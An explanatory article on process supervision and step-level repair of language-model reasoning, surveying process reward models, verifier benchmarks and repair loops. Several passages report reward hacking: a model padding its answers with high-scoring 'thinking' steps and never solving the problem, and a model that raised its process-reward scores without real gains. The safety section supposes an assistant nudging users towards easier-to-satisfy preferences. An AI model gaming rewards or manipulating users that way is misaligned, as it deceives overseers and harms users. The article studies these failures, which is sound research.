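# Process supervision and step-level repair of language-model reasoning, and why feedback loops fail

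## How a model repairs its reasoning step by step

Process supervision is feedback on each step of a language model's written reasoning, while outcome supervision covers only the final answer. Programmers can use step feedback to train a model, or give it to a model that has just answered a question so that the model keeps the good part of its work and rewrites the rest. A repair loop repeats this checking and rewriting, and one check followed by one rewrite is a round. Programmers use repair loops for mathematics, code and agents that operate other software. A loop can correct a mistake, leave it in place, or spoil an answer that was already right.

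### Steps, answers and verdicts

A language model produces text by predicting it a small piece at a time, and it can write out its working before it gives an answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, called this series of intermediate reasoning steps a "chain of thought" and elicited it by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. A step is one unit of the working, such as a line of a calculation or one inference in a proof. The boundaries between steps are a matter of convention. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, treated each line of text as a step, while in other systems the model puts tags around each step.

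A small word problem from Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction*, shows what is at stake. Mary had 100 clients on day 1 and 50 more on day 2. By day 3 the total was 500. How many clients did she have on day 3? A model's solution runs, in substance:

1. Day 1: 100 clients.
2. Day 2: 150 clients.
3. Day 3: 500 clients.
4. Sum: 100 + 150 + 500 = 500.
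5. Answer: 500.

The mistake is in step 3, which takes the total for all three days as the figure for day 3. The right answer is 500 − 100 − 150 = 250. (This reads "50 more" as 50 more than the day before. Wu and colleagues read it that way too, since they place the first error at step 3.)

Outcome supervision compares 500 with 250 and gives the whole solution one verdict, "wrong". Process supervision judges each step, marking steps 1 and 2 as correct and step 3 as wrong. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) stop labelling at the first wrong step, which simplifies the comparison between the two kinds of feedback. Both then give the same information about a correct solution, and both reveal that an incorrect solution contains a mistake, but only process supervision shows where it is. They also differ when a solution reaches the right number by bad reasoning,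 because a check of the final answer accepts it.

Annotators need a rule for identifying the first wrong step. Uesato and colleagues asked theirs to find the first major mistake, meaning a step that either states something incorrect or has to be undone to reach the right solution. Every step before it gets the label "correct", while that step and all later ones get "incorrect", even if a later step is true by itself.

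A verifier is anything that gives such verdicts, whether a trained model, a prompted language model, or an ordinary program. A process reward model, or PRM, is a model trained to score each step. ("Reward" comes from reinforcement learning, which uses numerical scores to train a model towards higher-scoring outputs.) The training labels may come from people who mark the steps of solutions, or from an automatic procedure, such as having a model finish a solution many times from a given step and counting how often it reaches the known answer.

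The name PRM covers two kinds of model. Lightman and colleagues train theirs to predict whether each step is correct, while the verifier that Wu and colleagues use predicts whether a step will lead to the correct answer. A true remark that doesn't help reach the answer scores well only on the first measure, and an error from which the model usually recovers scores well only on the second.

PRMs also differ in what they output. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) separates discriminative PRMs, which return only a score, from generative ones, which write a critique first and then score the step. For repair, a low score shows where to look, while a correct critique can also explain what went wrong.

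### Training a model and repairing an answer

In training, step feedback changes the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that determine what it writes, so it affects every later answer. In repair, the weights stay fixed and only the answer at hand changes. The feedback is either added to the prompt as text or used only to choose where to cut the old solution. If the same model is given the same question tomorrow, it may well take 500 for the day-3 figure again.

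Pan, Saxon and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*, call these training-time correction and post-hoc correction. They place generation-time correction between the two, with feedback steering the model as it writes. Post-hoc correction has the practical advantage of working on models whose weights the user cannot change.

The phrase "process supervision" is used loosely. Lightman and colleagues use it for the labels that train their PRM, and in their experiments the model that writes the solutions is not trained on those labels. A claim that process supervision works might therefore be about training a verifier, training a solver, or repairing one answer, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others. A PRM could be excellent at picking the best of a hundred finished solutions and still be a poor guide to a rewrite, since picking the best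 solution does not require identifying which line went wrong in the others.

Some systems combine training with repair during an answer. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) describes a model whose solutions mix three types of step: ordinary steps, error-detection steps that mark the previous step as incorrect, and fixed steps that replace the incorrect one. Training updates the model's weights so that it gets better at producing all three. The model then repairs its reasoning within a single answer, during which the weights don't change.

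### One loop from start to finish

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides self-correction into an initial response, feedback on it, and a refinement. The reviser, the model that refines the response, is often the same model that wrote it. StepCo (Wu and colleagues) follows this pattern and uses a separately trained process reward model (PRM) as its verifier.

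For the five-step solution above, the verifier receives the question with step 1 and returns a score, then the question with steps 1 and 2, and so on to the end. If the scores were 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and the threshold for passing were 0.5, step 3 would be the first to fail. The loop would then keep steps 1 and 2 and treat steps 3 to 5 as suspect.

The reviser now gets the question, the old solution, the low score of step 3, and an instruction to rewrite from that step on to make a correct answer more likely. A successful rewrite of step 3 sets the three-day total to 500 and subtracts: 500 − 100 − 150 = 250. The later steps follow from that. The verifier scores the new version, every step clears the threshold, and the loop returns 250.

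The feedback indicated only where the error probably started. It included nothing about totals, so the reviser still had to infer that 500 was a sum over three days.

The repair also depends on flagging the right step. Step 4 contains an arithmetic error, since 100 + 150 + 500 is 750. A verifier that checked only sums would flag step 4 and pass step 3, which has no sum in it. The loop would then keep "Day 3: 500 clients" and regenerate only what follows, but no continuation could reach 250 without contradicting step 3. StepCo would not correct step 3 in later rounds, because each round starts its search for a faulty step where the previous rewrite began.

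StepCo limits the number of rounds so that the loop ends even if the verifier never approves a solution. In that case, it returns the last attempt, which may be no better than the first.

Step-level repair keeps the steps before the first suspected error and rewrites the solution from that point on. Designs differ in the information they give the reviser. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), the basic procedure cuts the solution just before the faulty step and has the model continue from there. A variant also adds to the prompt the model's verdict on the failed attempt and its account of where that attempt first went wrong.

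### Where the feedback comes from

The most readily available source of feedback is the model itself. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calls this intrinsic self-correction: the model reviews its own answer, writes down any problems, and answers again with those notes in view, all without outside help. The worry is that whatever led the model to read 500 as the day-3 figure will also lead it to approve that reading on review.

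A model can generate feedback on its own reasoning from its internal computations instead of in words. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text through a few of their many sub-networks. Its RoCo-Rethink method turns these routing choices into a confidence score for each step, keeps everything before the least confident step, and regenerates the rest. It repeats this until the answer stops changing or it reaches the limit on rounds. Because every solution has a least confident step, the method selects something to rewrite even when the solution is flawless.

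A second source is a separate verifier that can be wrong, such as a PRM or a second language model prompted to act as a critic. Because it is trained differently from the solver, it may catch errors the solver misses, but it also makes its own mistakes. A program that runs tests on generated code usually belongs in this category too. Each test result may be reliable, but code can pass every test and still fail on an untested input.

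The third source is a sound checker, one that never accepts a wrong output under its formal rules. The standard example is the proof assistant Lean. People or models write definitions, statements and proofs in Lean's formal language, and a small core program called the kernel only checks the proofs. If the kernel accepts a proof, the statement follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms in use.

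That guarantee is limited. The Lean manual warns that whether a theorem has a valid proof is a separate question from what the theorem means. Someone has to translate the problem about Mary's clients into formal language, and if the translation says that day 2 brought 50 clients instead of 150, Lean can accept a proof that day 3 brought 350 without making an error. Soundness is also a property of the rules, and the kernel that implements them is software that can have bugs. A release note from Lean (2026), dated 28 July, reports the repair of a kernel flaw that let a malicious program get any statement accepted, including false ones.

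### Four ways a round can turn out

A verifier's false acceptance rate is the probability that it passes a wrong solution, and its false rejection rate is the probability that it rejects a right one. A false acceptance ends the loop with the mistake still in the answer. A false rejection does no harm by itself, because the solution is still right when the reviser receives it.

The reviser's fix rate is the probability that one revision turns a wrong solution into a right one, and its damage rate is the probability that one revision turns a right solution into a wrong one. A revision may also replace one wrong answer with another, or reword a right one without making it wrong. In *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) base their account of repair loops on these two rates and two for the verifier, which separates the verifier's failures from the reviser's. All four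 rates are averages, and the same verifier may err far more often on one problem than on another.

A revision can look reasonable and still make a correct answer wrong. Huang and colleagues print a transcript in which GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, works out what Terry spends on yogurt in 30 days if he eats two a day and they are sold at four for $5. The model correctly calculated a cost of $2.50 a day and $75 in total. It was then prompted to find problems with its answer, which presumes that there are some. It correctly calculated that a pack of four lasts two days, so Terry needs 15 packs, but it multiplied 15 by the daily cost of $2.50 instead of the pack price of $5 and changed its answer to $37.50.

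The same thing can happen with Mary's clients. Suppose the first solution is right: 100, then 150, then 250. The verifier scores step 2 as though "50 more" meant 50 clients on day 2, and the step falls below the threshold, a false rejection. The reviser keeps step 1, changes day 2 to 50, and gets 500 − 100 − 50 = 350, damaging a correct solution. The verifier then falsely accepts the new version because it matches the misreading. The loop returns 350 after one rejection and one acceptance, the same sequence of verdicts as in the run that went from 500 to 250.

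## Controlled comparisons of process and outcome supervision

The first broad comparison of process and outcome supervision found little difference in how often a model reached the right answer, but a larger one in how often it got there by valid steps. Uesato and colleagues ran it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems with a wrong answer, and reasoning error (which they call trace error), the share of correctly answered problems in which human annotators found at least one wrong step.

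In one example, the model has to work out how many face masks Tyrion uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. It correctly calculates six masks a day. It then writes that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplies by two and gets the correct answer, 12.

The researchers started every model they trained from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. One version learned from final answers only. It wrote many solutions to each training problem, and the researchers trained it on those that ended in the right number. Another version learned to imitate step-by-step solutions written by people. At test time, each version wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns to predict whether a solution will end in the right answer, while their process reward model (PRM)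 learned from human judgments of steps.

| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written steps | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written steps | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written steps | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

With majority voting, training on human-written steps lowered final-answer error by about one point and reasoning error by about eight. The eight-point figure is rough because annotators read 200 solutions per model and often disagreed. The reported reasoning error of 19.8% for one model would be 7.9% counting only errors that both raters found, and 31.7% counting errors that either rater found.

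The last two rows show that the ORM did nearly as well as the PRM on reasoning error, even though it was trained without step labels. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

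### A larger comparison on harder problems

Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and far more step labels, and this time process supervision gave better results on final answers too. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for ambiguous cases such as a valid step that is a poor suggestion.

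Most of the labelled solutions had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current PRM. Such a solution is informative because the PRM must have scored at least one step incorrectly. As a result, only 14.2% of the solutions in the dataset were correct, although 73.1% of the steps were.

To compare whole solutions, a PRM's step scores must be combined into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, which gives the estimated probability that every step is correct. The illustrative scores for Mary's clients, 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, multiply to about 0.002. The product slightly penalises long solutions, since ten steps at 0.95 each give 0.60. Using the lowest step score instead made little difference (77.6% of problems solved, against 78.2% with the product).

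Those percentages come from best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N solutions independently and the verifier picks the one it scores highest. A model fine-tuned from GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and the solution the PRM picked had the right answer for 78.2% of the problems. The ORM did only slightly better than a majority vote, and the PRM's lead over both grew with N. On the easiest problems, the ORM's choices got slightly worse as N rose, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the ORM scores highest. On 234 questions from recent American school exams and mathematics contests, the PRM scored 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and a majority vote 61.3%.

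In the large-scale experiment, the ORM trained on a different and roughly ten times larger set of solutions than the PRM, so the result does not isolate the effect of the type of supervision. A second experiment trained small reward models on identical solutions, using the large PRM in place of human labellers. Each small model trained on one of three kinds of label: the large PRM's assessment of each step, its assessment of the whole solution, or a check of the final answer. The models trained on step labels were best at selecting correct solutions at every training-set size. Those trained on whole-solution labels came second, ahead of those trained on final-answer checks, which mark a solution correct even when it reaches the right answer through wrong steps.

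Neither the amount of data nor its selection can explain that gap. But the labels came from a model, so the experiment shows only that a small verifier learns more from a good judge's step verdicts than from the same judge's overall verdict.

Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference between their result and the GSM8K result to scale. In their experiments, a small amount of process supervision also performed about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision. Uesato and colleagues, who reported the GSM8K result, had step labels for only 1,560 solutions.

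The researchers never gave the solver a faulty solution to revise, so none of the 78.2% came from repair. Some of the PRM's mistakes would matter more in a repair loop, where accepting a wrong solution would end the search for errors. In one problem, Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, Bob moves one back, and the question is how likely the two bags are to match. The PRM chose a solution that counts 5 favourable cases out of 30 and answers 1/6. There are actually 10 favourable cases, because Bob's bag holds two balls of the colour Alice gave him, so the answer is 1/3.

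### The safety argument

Lightman and colleagues also considered process supervision safer because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse, and so should produce reasoning that people can follow. Outcome supervision rewards a proxy, which a model can in the worst case learn to exploit. Safety methods sometimes reduce performance, and researchers call this loss an alignment tax. In this comparison, process supervision performed better than outcome supervision, which they call a "negative alignment tax".

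Uesato and colleagues give a more specific version of the argument, about tampering. If training rewards an assistant for a user's overall satisfaction, the assistant can get more reward by nudging the user towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action on its own merits, an action gets no extra reward for later changing the user's preferences. Training then no longer encourages the nudging, although it remains possible.

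Neither group tested this. Lightman and colleagues trained only verifiers, and Uesato and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of math problems with no user to manipulate. They also expect the two kinds of supervision to agree more in mathematics than elsewhere, because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, whereas manipulating a user may well raise the satisfaction that user reports.

### Labels from sampled continuations

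Human step labels are expensive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with sampling. They cut a solution after a given step, have a model finish it N times, and count the number K of continuations that reach the known answer. The step then gets one of two labels:

- soft label = K / N
- hard label = 1 if K is at least 1, otherwise 0

In the faulty solution about Mary's clients, suppose N = 4 and three of the four continuations from step 2 reach the correct answer, 250. Step 2 gets a soft label of 0.75 and a hard label of 1. Step 3 wrongly gives 500 clients for day 3, but suppose one of its four continuations treats 500 as the total instead and reaches 250. Step 3 then gets a soft label of 0.25 but still gets a hard label of 1, the same as a correct step.

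Sampling more continuations makes a false step more likely to get a hard label of 1. If each continuation has a 10% chance of recovering from the false step, the probability of that label with N continuations is 1 − 0.9^N, which is 34% for N = 4 and 57% for N = 8. When Wang and colleagues checked 160 steps by hand, hard labels were 86% accurate at N = 4 and less accurate for larger N, while soft labels moved closer to the human labels as N grew. Verifiers trained on either kind of label performed about equally well.

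Both labels measure how likely a particular model is to succeed when it continues from a step, not whether the step is correct. A correct step just before a hard calculation may score 0 because the model always fails the calculation, and a repair loop that relied on the score would cut the solution at the wrong step.

The soft label is also only an estimate of that chance. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) note that resampling from the same step would give a different K. With a true chance of 50% and N = 16, K has a standard deviation of 2, so labels of 0.375 and 0.625 are both plausible. Their BetaPRM predicts the chance of success and how reliable that prediction is. In best-of-16 selection on mathematics problems with images, it averaged 1.3 to 3.4 points more than a PRM trained on the plain ratio K/N.

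Math-Shepherd's step scores beat outcome scores despite the noise. When choosing among 256 solutions from a LLaMA2-70B model, its PRM got 44.5% of MATH problems right, against 40.4% for an ORM. The lead on GSM8K was smaller (93.2% against 91.8%). Wang and colleagues also used the scores as rewards to train the smaller Mistral-7B. Outcome rewards raised its accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 31.3%, and step rewards raised it to 33.0%, so outcome rewards alone could produce over half of the gain.

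All of this information came from final answers, so human judgement of the steps can't explain the advantage. Producing the information took extra computation, with eight continuations for every step of the training solutions. After the verifier had helped to train the model, choosing among the improved model's MATH solutions by PRM score gave 41.1%, below the 42.3% of a majority vote.

### The case against step rewards in training

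*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a strong reasoning model by reinforcement learning without scoring individual steps. For mathematics and code, the rewards came from rules that checked the final answer or ran tests, plus a reward for correct formatting. The first version's accuracy on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

DeepSeek said it avoided learned reward models because of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without getting better at the task. Retraining the reward model to counter this would also have required more computing power and complicated the process. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a study of how research projects develop, DeepSeek also gave two reasons for dropping PRMs in particular. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning, and hard to judge whether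 an intermediate step is correct.

This was an engineering decision, not a controlled comparison. The point about reward hacking also applies to learned outcome models. The result still shows that a model can learn to reason well without step rewards.

*Stop Summation* (2025) shows that if training adds up the step scores, a model can increase its reward by writing more high-scoring steps. In one run, the model learned to output only "thinking" steps and never solved the problem. The paper proposes crediting each step with the lowest score from that point on. For a solution with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, adding five steps at 0.9 raises the sum from 2.0 to 6.5 but leaves the minimum at 0.2.

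A theoretical objection came from Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* They prove that outcome supervision need not be much harder to learn from than process supervision, in terms of the amount of data required. Each step in their model has a true reward, and the outcome label is the sum of these rewards over a solution of H steps. Given n solutions with only their totals, one fits a step-reward function whose sums match the totals as closely as possible. The fitted rewards can then go to any learning method that expects process supervision. For any policy (a rule for choosing steps), the error in its estimated average total is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times

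H^(3/2) × √( C × log(|R| / δ) / n )

Here |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, and C measures coverage as the largest ratio between how often the policy takes an action in a state and how often the policy that produced the data does. The theorem assumes that the data are independent samples from one policy, that the true reward function is among the candidates, and that the total reward is a sum of step rewards. The theorem is useful only if C is moderate. If solutions are twice as long, keeping the same bound requires eight times as many of them, so the number required grows polynomially with length rather than exponentially.

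The coverage condition is hard to meet for language models. If the state is all the text so far, the last state and action identify the whole solution, so C has to cover entire solutions. A policy that is twice as likely as the old one to take each of 20 particular steps gives a C of about a million. The same C applies to process supervision, so its comparison with outcome supervision still holds, but the bound is weak for both.

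The theorem bounds the error in a policy's average total reward. A reward function that assigns all the reward to the last step can match the totals perfectly, so the theorem also doesn't show that outcome labels reveal where an error is. Matching the totals may be enough for training, but a repair loop needs the error's location to cut the reasoning at the right step.

Jia and colleagues also prove a result relevant to Math-Shepherd's labels. A step's advantage, the change it makes to the expected result, can serve as an optimal process reward, while the expected result itself can mislead. In the example above, step 3 has a success chance of 0.25, which might only mean that the problem is hard. Its advantage is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, which shows that something went wrong there.

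### Combining step scores with answer checks

DeepSeek's training method, GRPO, samples a group of solutions to one problem and rewards each according to how it compares with the group's average. If every solution is wrong, as is common on hard problems, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) found that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model failed every attempt on 45.6% of MATH problems before training, and on 39.9% after one pass through the data.

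VeriGate uses PRM scores only when every solution in a group is wrong. Each step's reward is then the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps, measured against the group's average. If a group contains both right and wrong solutions, the answer check alone determines the rewards.

Average accuracy over six benchmarks rose from 24.8% with plain GRPO to 27.8% with step scores for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and from 42.0% to 43.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model. The paper's headline gains of about 20% and 12% are averages of relative improvements, so one more AIME problem solved out of 30 counts as a 50% gain for the larger model. An outcome-only variant of GRPO also reached 26.6% with the smaller model, so the evidence for adding step scores is positive but modest.

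The same experiments support DeepSeek's worry. When PRM scores entirely replaced the answer check, the smaller model ended at 31.2% on GSM8K, compared with 71.1% with outcome rewards. On a set of hard problems, its PRM scores rose but its answers hardly improved, and a second PRM not used in training gave its solutions very low scores. The larger model lost almost nothing (92.0% compared with 92.3%), so the damage depends on the model.

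VeriGate's proof of resistance to reward hacking covers only distortions that shift or rescale all of a problem's scores in the same way. It doesn't cover padding one solution with high-scoring steps, the trick described in *Stop Summation*.

Another approach is to correct the PRM. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) attribute PRMs' bias towards approving steps partly to data like PRM800K, in which most steps are correct. On PRMBench, a test of step-level judgement, a widely used Qwen PRM accepted 69.3% of wrong steps and rejected only 4.3% of correct ones. Their method, PRISM, trains the PRM on pairs of a correct and an incorrect next step after the same beginning, so that it learns to score the correct one higher. It creates extra incorrect examples by presenting a later step of the same solution too early. Acceptance of wrong steps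 fell to 47.1%, but rejection of correct steps rose to 12.7%.

They argue that this trade is worth making, because false acceptances put a ceiling on best-of-N selection. Suppose a share p of solutions is right, and a verifier that only accepts or rejects passes every right solution and a share ρ0 of the wrong ones. As N grows, the chance of choosing a right solution approaches

p / (p + (1 − p) × ρ0)

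If half of the model's solutions are correct (p = 0.5) and the verifier accepts 20% of the wrong ones (ρ0 = 0.2), accuracy can't exceed 83%, however many solutions the model writes. The paper's claim that false rejections just slow the search holds only if the verifier never accepts a wrong solution. If this verifier also rejected 30% of the correct solutions, the maximum accuracy would drop to 78%.

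PRISM raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score from 31.2% to 42.5% when used as the only training reward, but scores on two harder benchmarks fell slightly. The 31.2% matches VeriGate's PRM-only result, so even the corrected PRM remains far below the 71.1% achieved by training with answer checking alone.

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, combine the two signals inside the PRM itself. Labels that stop at the first error miss any later recovery, and a right answer does not prove that every step was valid. Their model therefore estimates, for each step, a probability b of breaking valid reasoning and a probability r of repairing invalid reasoning:

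P(valid after) = P(valid before) × (1 − b) + P(invalid before) × r

If the reasoning has a 10% chance of being valid, and the next step has a 5% chance of breaking valid reasoning (b = 0.05) and an 80% chance of repairing invalid reasoning (r = 0.8), the chance of validity rises to about 82%. Step labels train the intermediate estimates, and final-answer labels train the last one. Using a fifth of PRM800K plus outcome labels, the method beat the Qwen PRM by an average of 5.6% in beam search, which extends the most promising partial solutions, and by 2.1% in reinforcement learning. The method's PRM estimates whether text that a model has already written repairs the reasoning, but it does not rewrite that text.

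### Between selection and repair

Nearly all of these experiments used the verdicts to choose among finished solutions, steer a search or change a model's weights. They did not give a reviser the verdicts along with a faulty solution, so their results don't provide a fix rate or a damage rate.

Li and colleagues come closest to a repair loop. When BetaPRM's scores leave the choice between solutions uncertain, their search takes a strong runner-up, cuts it at the earliest step with a low score and samples new continuations from there. If no score is low enough, it cuts at the most uncertain step. Compared with ordinary best-of-16, this search generated up to 34% less text and also improved accuracy. The new continuations join a pool that still contains the old solutions, so a bad one does no harm unless the verifier scores it above the others, whereas a loop that overwrites its only answer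 has no earlier solution to fall back on.

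## Tests of whether verifiers find the first wrong step

Step-level repair works only if the verifier flags the right step, which best-of-N experiments don't test. Several research groups have built benchmarks that do.

### How the benchmarks work

The verifier gets a problem and a solution split into numbered steps, and must name the earliest wrong step or say that there is none. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 such cases. The problems range from GSM8K's grade-school questions to Olympiad mathematics, and the solutions come from twelve open models. Annotators with doctoral-level mathematical expertise marked the first error in each solution. They ignored later errors because it is often unclear whether a step that builds on a false value is correct.

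Three annotators had to agree on each solution's label, and the researchers dropped the solution if no three out of five did. This removed about 30% of solutions, probably including some of the hardest to judge.

Among solutions with the right final answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, and 32.2% and 51.8% on the two Olympiad-level sets. Uesato and colleagues' view that wrong steps rarely lead to right answers in mathematics therefore fits grade-school problems much better than Olympiad problems.

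ProcessBench's F1 score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies:

F1 = 2 × A_wrong × A_right / (A_wrong + A_right)

A_wrong is the share of flawed solutions for which the verifier identifies the exact first wrong step, and A_right is the share of flawless solutions that it passes. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. A verifier that accepts every solution has an A_right of 100% and an A_wrong of 0%, which gives an ordinary average of 50% but an F1 of 0. One small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, came close to this on an Olympiad-level set. It passed 99.1% of flawless solutions but identified the first wrong step in only 2.1% of flawed ones, for an F1 of 4.1.

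For flawless solutions, the false rejection rate is 1 − A_right. For flawed solutions, 1 − A_wrong can be higher than the false acceptance rate, because it also counts solutions that the verifier rejects but for which it identifies the wrong step. After that mistake, a repair loop continues to search for errors, but the reviser starts from the wrong place.

### An early test of finding and correcting mistakes

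*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) tested error finding and error correction separately. Its dataset, BIG-Bench Mistake, contains 2,186 step-by-step solutions written by Google's PaLM 2. The five tasks are sorting words, tracking shuffled objects, logical deduction, multi-step arithmetic and closing brackets in the right order, none of which requires expert knowledge. Human annotators agreed almost perfectly on the first mistake in the four tasks they labelled, and a program labelled most of the bracket task.

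GPT-4 did best of the five models, but it correctly located the first wrong step, or correctly reported no mistake, in only 52.9% of cases. It reached that figure when it gave a yes-or-no verdict on each step. Its accuracy was 43.4% when it reasoned about each step before the verdict, and 39.8% when it named the location in a single answer.

Across the models, more elaborate checking led to more false alarms on flawless solutions. Tyen and colleagues suggest that every extra check gives the model another chance to report a mistake. If a verifier wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps, it has about a 40% chance of rejecting at least one step in a flawless ten-step solution.

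To test correction, the researchers used the human labels to cut each of PaLM 2's flawed solutions just before the first mistake. The model then generated up to eight new versions of the faulty step and continued the solution from one that differed from the original. It received no explanation of the mistake. For comparison, the researchers repeated the procedure at randomly chosen locations.

| Task | Wrong answers fixed (true location) | Right answers spoiled (true location) | Wrong answers fixed (random location) | Right answers spoiled (random location) |
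|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.1% | 11.8% | 15.6% |
| Shuffled objects | 43.9% | 6.7% | 20.4% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 11.4% | 21.6% | 13.3% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 0.0% | 10.6% | 8.9% |
| Brackets | 18.1% | 6.8% | 5.2% | 15.9% |

Wrong answers were 1.7 to 3.5 times as likely to be corrected when the procedure was given the true location of the mistake rather than a random one. Even with the true location, more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong in every task, so the title's claim that models "can correct" their errors slightly overstates the result. The rates at which right answers became wrong are rough, since the 11.1% for word sorting is five solutions out of 45. With true locations, the procedure did not change solutions without mistakes, so every right answer it made wrong came from a solution that contained a mistake.

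The overall effect of such a repair depends on how many answers were right beforehand. On the shuffled-objects task, Tyen and colleagues calculate that accuracy would rise to 68.6% if it started at 50%, but would fall to 92.8% if it started at 99%.

In a simulation where some mistake locations were wrong, gains outweighed losses on most tasks once 60–70% of the locations were correct. The researchers trained a small classifier on four tasks at a time and tested it on the fifth. It located mistakes better than a prompted PaLM 2 on four of the five tasks, but its best accuracy was only 37.7%. They did not test repeated rounds of repair.

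### The best scores of 2025 and 2026

Reasoning models, which are further trained to write long working before they answer, are much better at finding these mistakes. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) report that OpenAI's o3 located between 64.3% (word sorting) and 92.0% (shuffled objects) of the mistakes in the same dataset, compared with 17.1% to 62.3% for GPT-4. The benefit of long reasoning depends on the task. On word sorting, a version of Qwen3-30B with long reasoning reached 50.8% accuracy, compared with 2.8% for a version without it, but their accuracy on arithmetic was almost the same (76.4% and 76.0%).

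Reasoning models also led on ProcessBench from the start. OpenAI's o1-mini, prompted as a critic, had an average F1 of 87.9, compared with 61.9 for GPT-4o. A PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's sampled labels reached only 31.5, although such PRMs had been useful for choosing among finished solutions. A PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K's human labels reached 56.5. Gan and colleagues likewise found that a PRM trained on automatic pseudo-labels scored very low on ProcessBench, and concluded that step annotations matter especially for locating errors.

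Verifiers scored lower on harder problems. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had experts label all 1,860 steps of 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to recent Olympiad-level problems. GPT-5 was the best verifier, with an F1 of 69.7 when asked directly for the first error and 75.7 when it gave a verdict on every step. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM scored 37.3, down from 78.3 on ProcessBench. In a related test, which required judging every step, the open model gpt-oss-120B improved from 61.5 to 74.6 when it reasoned for longer. A majority vote over many short checks by a smaller model from the same family brought no meaningful gain.

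*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested verifiers on 888 model-written proofs in undergraduate and doctoral-level mathematics. The verifier had to give the right verdict, locate the errors and explain them correctly. Another model compared its output with an expert's analysis. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored highest with 65.1, followed by GPT-5.5 with 64.9.

GPT-5.5 scored 76.0 on verdicts alone. Of the invalid proofs, it rejected 73.3% but gave an adequate explanation for only 55.1%. About a quarter of its correct rejections would therefore have given a reviser wrong or incomplete feedback.

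General reasoning models prompted as critics achieved all these top scores, but specialised training can still help. Kong and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model to write critiques, using about 2,000 expert annotations and 1,200 repaired proofs. On 94 held-out proofs it scored 79.1 with one check per proof, and 82.1 when it checked each proof eight times and accepted only those that passed every check. GPT-5.5 scored 70.6. These scores measure only the verdict on whether a proof is correct, so they don't show that the trained model locates errors better.

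### Verifiers that are too strict or too lenient

Verifiers with similar overall scores can fail in different ways. On the 888 proofs, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid ones. In 94 of those cases it was too strict, for example by counting a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as an error. It also accepted 112 invalid proofs. The much smaller Intern-S2 rejected only 17 valid proofs but accepted 251 invalid ones.

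Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, found that they could adjust a verifier's tendency to accept or reject steps without retraining it. In one example, a solution simplifies (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44, but the correct result is x + 59. The verifier repeated the wrong arithmetic and accepted it. The researchers suspected that the tendency is already present in the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally, before it writes the paragraph that checks the step.

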